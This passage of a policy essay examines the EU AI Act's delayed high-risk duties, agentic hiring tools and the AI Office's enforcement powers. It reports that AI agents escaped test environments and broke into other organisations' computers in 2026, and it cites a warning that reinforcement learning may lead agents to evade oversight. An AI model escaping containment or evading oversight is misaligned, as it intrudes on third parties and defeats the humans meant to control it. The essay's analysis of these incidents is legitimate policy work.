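| Campaign groups oppose any delay | 80% | 95% | About 0.84 | 46% |
| People who want the law to work accept a short delay | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |

The companies' request barely changes the starting belief, because they would probably have asked for a delay anyway. Their record provides some evidence for this. In the summer of 2025, DigitalEurope's director general also called a one-year delay of the Data Act "essential", citing unclear rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote a court document in which Google described its success in slowing down an EU privacy law.

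Digital rights groups would probably oppose a delay even if it were justified, so their opposition is also weak evidence about readiness. Their specific claims, such as those about who held up the standards, can still be right and need checking separately.

An interested party's request can be more informative when it includes details. DigitalEurope tied its request for high-risk systems to the publication of standards, a condition anyone can verify. The chief executives asked for a two-year delay that also covered general-purpose models, partly because the code of practice was late. Their request went well beyond what the missing high-risk standards could justify.

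#### Supporters of the law who accepted some delay

The most useful opinions come from people who wanted the law to succeed but still thought it needed more time. Kai Zenner and Sebastian Hallensleben come close to this position in an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, written while the Commission was still considering a pause. They argued that a few more months to prepare for the high-risk duties "might even be imperative". But they called it a major strategic error to use the need for preparation to justify a long suspension of enforcement, and they warned the EU against giving in to American pressure.

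Neither man is neutral. Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, though he wrote in a personal capacity. Hallensleben chaired the CEN and CENELEC committee responsible for the AI standards, and was chief trust officer at the company Resaro. His committee was late and stood to benefit from a longer deadline, and he was unusually well placed to know how much work remained, so his support for a delay of only a few months is significant.

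Zenner and Hallensleben's article and former negotiator Caroli's concern about late enforcement structures are evidence that the rules were not ready, but much weaker evidence for a 16-month delay. Zenner and Hallensleben wrote before anyone knew that the human oversight standard might not appear until late 2027, so they might have accepted a longer delay later, but their article does not commit them to one.

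Zenner and Hallensleben also wanted the EU to take the opportunity to improve the system. They proposed a single package of compliance help for small companies and raised the idea of a central agency to enforce digital laws. The Omnibus moved partly towards centralised enforcement by giving the AI Office more power.

### Critics of the law who doubt the delay

By the same logic, doubts about the delay carry more weight when they come from people who think the Act is too strict, because we might expect them to welcome any relief for companies. Raposo, one such critic, objects that new dates leave the Act's design faults in place.

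One of Raposo's examples is the regulatory sandbox. A company that joins one and follows the agreed plan in good faith is protected from fines, but it remains liable for any harm it causes and gets no tax relief for accepting close supervision. Governments now have an extra year to open their sandboxes, but this doesn't make joining more attractive. Another example is the threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations used in training, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk. She thinks only a few leading developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses it.

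Schrepel made a similar point before the Commission published its proposal, arguing that a pause exposes design flaws but cannot fix them. The Act's drafters began with rules based on how people use AI, then had to add separate rules for general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared. He expects technology to outgrow the revised rules too, and considers the Act's yearly reviews and delegated acts too slow to keep up.

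These arguments are strongest against the hope that time alone will improve the rules. They are weaker against the official reason, since Raposo herself lists unfinished standards as a defect and more time can help to finish them. She is also right that uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers and money to cope with it. If the uncertainty lasts until December 2027, a large company that signed the chief executives' letter will manage it more easily than a start-up.

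Schrepel's remedy is to build monitoring into the law. Authorities would collect data on the law's effects, and lawmakers would have to revise it once the number of incidents or small companies' compliance costs passed a set threshold. This monitoring would require duties that already apply to companies, so for high-risk AI it could not start before December 2027.

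## Does the delay matter more because AI is advancing quickly?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. The EU's duties that deal with such incidents still apply from their original dates. The Omnibus postponed the rules for AI in hiring, lending and similar uses, so fast AI progress makes the delay more harmful only to the extent that those systems change as a result.

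### The most capable models kept their timetable

The AI Act sets extra duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause very large-scale harm. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it was trained with less computation than the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, sets out what providers of models with systemic risk must also do:

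- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it);
- assess and reduce its risks;
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These duties have applied since August 2025. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

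These duties concern what a model could do regardless of who uses it, so none of them gives a recruiter the power to overrule a ranking. That power falls under Article 14, which covers a person's ability to oversee a particular system.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying it could recall a model in extreme cases.

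The Commission first used these powers in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Virkkunen said the first set went to about ten companies and the second to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report. The second set alone went to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq.

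Accounts differ on whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" about an AI system, although the AI Office can fine it for a misleading reply. A different article governs requests about models, and Mondaq reads it as a power to require answers.

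In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Both had already volunteered documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act's scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result.

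In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

These powers may not reach far enough. The Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported a similar incident in September, and legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend. Four members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Regnier replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*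 reports this exchange. It also puts the AI Office's staff at around 125 and says the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders.

People who think the EU does too little about the most capable models therefore have a reasonable argument, but it is about the scope and enforcement of Chapter V. Starting the high-risk duties on time would not have closed the research exemption or given the AI Office more staff.

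### New powers over systems built on a provider's own model

The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office's supervision of some hiring tools. Articles 75 to 75d set out its powers as sole supervisor of most systems built by the same developer as their underlying model. The Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

Suppose a model developer sells its own hiring agent. The AI Office can order the company to provide access to the agent and explain how it works. It can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If the company offers to fix a fault, the Office can make that commitment binding. If the Office finds a breach, it can order a correction and impose a fine. A company that still does not comply faces further daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover.

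As an exception, national authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system on its own model may therefore remain under its national supervisor. An employer that buys a hiring agent from an unrelated company also remains under national supervision.

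Until December 2027, the AI Office has few duties to enforce against an AI hiring agent. If the Office inspected one and found that recruiters could not overrule it, there would be no breach of Article 14 to punish. The Office could act only on rules that already apply, such as the bans and the transparency duties, and its capacity to do so depends on funding. The European Parliament and Council require the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but leave the amount to the normal budget procedure.

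### How the two regimes meet in one hiring agent

The AI Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent counts as an AI system under the Act because the definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy". An agent used for recruitment or credit scoring therefore falls under the high-risk rules, while Chapter V covers the model it is built on.

A recruitment agent may screen CVs, rank candidates, question them by chat, schedule interviews and draft rejection emails. The table shows who has which duties when a company launches such an agent in December 2026.

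| Who | Main duties | Do they apply yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Document the model and inform the agent's provider. For systemic risk, also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | Yes, with extra time until 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 |
| Provider of the agent | Make sure candidates who chat with the agent know that it is a machine | Yes |
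| Provider of the agent | Build in human oversight, check training data and record the agent's operation | No |
| Employer | Assign a competent overseer, tell candidates about the agent, and suspend it if it appears to present a risk | No |

The AI Act requires that candidates be told they are dealing with a machine when the agent questions them by chat, but not yet when it rejects them based on their CVs. Data protection law still limits fully automated decisions.

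The duties on the model's developer can only partly fill this gap. They help the agent's provider learn about the model's known weaknesses, but testing the model for cyberattack or loss-of-control risks will not show whether an employer's agent ranks women lower, because that may depend on the employer's own criteria and records.

Candidates also have few grounds for a formal complaint. The AI Office has a complaints tool for AI systems under its authority, but the tool does not cover complaints about model developers' duties, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The agent's provider can complain about the model's developer through a separate channel. A rejected candidate cannot report the lack of an override as a breach either, because the duty to build one does not apply yet. The delay therefore removes the protection that applies most directly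 to candidates.

The delay may also allow agents onto the market that the original timetable would have excluded. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. If they are right, a company could not lawfully have launched such a hiring agent after 2 August 2026 under the old dates. Now it can launch one until December 2027, and the legacy exemption may let it keep the agent on the market afterwards, unless authorities treat the drift as a significant design change.

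### The argument that waiting costs more

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. Two later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months: the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), which uses tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

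If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, it doubles four times during a 16-month delay, increasing by a factor of 16. If agents could do two hours of a recruiter's work in August 2026, those available in December 2027 could do 32 hours, most of a working week. The 12-month delay for regulated products covers three doublings, a factor of eight.

The factor of 16 applies only to the end of the delay. If the harm from missing oversight grew at the same rate as task length, the average level of harm over a delay containing x doublings would be (2ˣ − 1) / (x ln 2) times the level at the start.

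| Doubling time | Doublings in 16 months | Increase by the end | Average over the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | About 2.5 | About 6 times | About 2.7 times the starting level |
| 4 months | 4 | 16 times | About 5.4 times the starting level |
| 89 days | About 5.5 | About 44 times | About 11 times the starting level |

On these assumptions, 16 months without oversight would cost several times as much as they would if AI stood still.

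METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which the best models had already reached, so nobody can be sure that the doubling has continued at the same rate. Most of METR's tasks are also software problems that a computer can mark, whereas employers often disagree about who the best candidate is. METR's headline figures are for tasks that an agent fails half the time. A recruiter would hardly trust such an agent, so employers would hand over shorter tasks than those figures suggest.

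European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has proposed talks with the main AI companies about pacing the technology's growth. If the companies slowed down, the delay would matter less.

### What task length leaves out

A more basic objection is that task length does not measure the harm done by a credit-scoring system. Scoring a loan application is a short task, and lenders used statistical formulas for it long before large language models. A scoring system that nobody has changed since 2020 can refuse the wrong people just as often in 2027 as in 2026. The harm depends on how many people it scores, how often it is wrong, and whether anyone can reverse its decisions. Models' progress in programming does not make any of these double every four months, and better models might make fewer mistakes.

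This objection works well for scoring tools but less well for agents. For an agent, task length is a rough guide to how much it can do before anyone needs to check. A recruiter who receives a ranking of 50 CVs can check it by reading some of the CVs. If an agent has spent a week screening, questioning and rejecting applicants, she would have to reconstruct hundreds of steps to check its work, and the rejection emails may already have gone out. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, creates a risk that agents will evade oversight.

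Fast progress therefore makes the delay more harmful mainly where employers and lenders use agents. The added harm depends on how many of them adopt agents before December 2027, which can't be predicted from task length. The legacy exemption makes the timing worse, because the most autonomous agents it covers are likely to be those launched just before the cut-off.

### The argument that rules improve with time

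The opposite argument is that lawmakers should not set rules for a technology before they understand it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Defenders of the delay can appeal to the first half of the dilemma. Parliament and the Council wrote the high-risk rules before agents were in wide use. According to research that Nannini and colleagues cite, the Act assumes separate products with stable risks and fixed roles for the companies involved, which suits agents badly because they adapt and delegate work. Security researchers published surveys of attacks on agents too late for the drafting cycle of the AI cybersecurity standard, but a standard finished in 2027 could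 take them into account.

The second half of the dilemma counts against the delay. Employers may reorganise their recruitment around agents they buy in 2026 and 2027, and would then resist expensive changes. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct later. An exemption with no end date makes correction harder, because it protects early designs from later rules.

His dilemma also applies less to Article 14 than to the technical standards that support it. The article requires that people be able to understand, override and stop a system, without prescribing how the system must work. This requirement still makes sense for an AI agent. The technical detail in the standards is more likely to become outdated, but standards organisations can revise it without changing the law. The dilemma is therefore a better reason to update the standards often than to delay the duty.

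### Did the delay come with a plan for agents?

If lawmakers had wanted time to learn about agents, they could have included a way to use what they learned. The Omnibus mentions agents only in Annex XIV, a list of codes showing which kinds of AI a conformity assessment body is qualified to assess. Code AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI", and the Commission can update the list as technology changes. The code may help authorities find qualified assessors, but it will rarely affect providers of hiring agents, who normally assess their own systems.

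Other measures that don't mention agents could still help with them. The Omnibus requires the Commission to write guidelines on the duties of employers and other deployers under Article 26. Those guidelines could explain how a recruiter should supervise an agent that works alone for a week, but they have no deadline and do not have to cover agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026.

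The standards are more promising. CEN and CENELEC have publicly recognised that agents raise distinct compliance problems, and the draft risk management standard requires providers to consider how autonomous a system is. The human oversight standard will almost certainly have to cover agents too, but the Future Society's warning that the standards will probably not fully address them still applies.

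Parliament and the Council banned AI-generated intimate imagery but made no comparable change for AI agents, and they did not cite a need to learn more about the technology as a reason for the delay. The delay could still lead to better rules for agents, but nobody has promised them. By December 2027, people will be able to check whether the human oversight standard and the guidelines tell employers how to supervise an agent.
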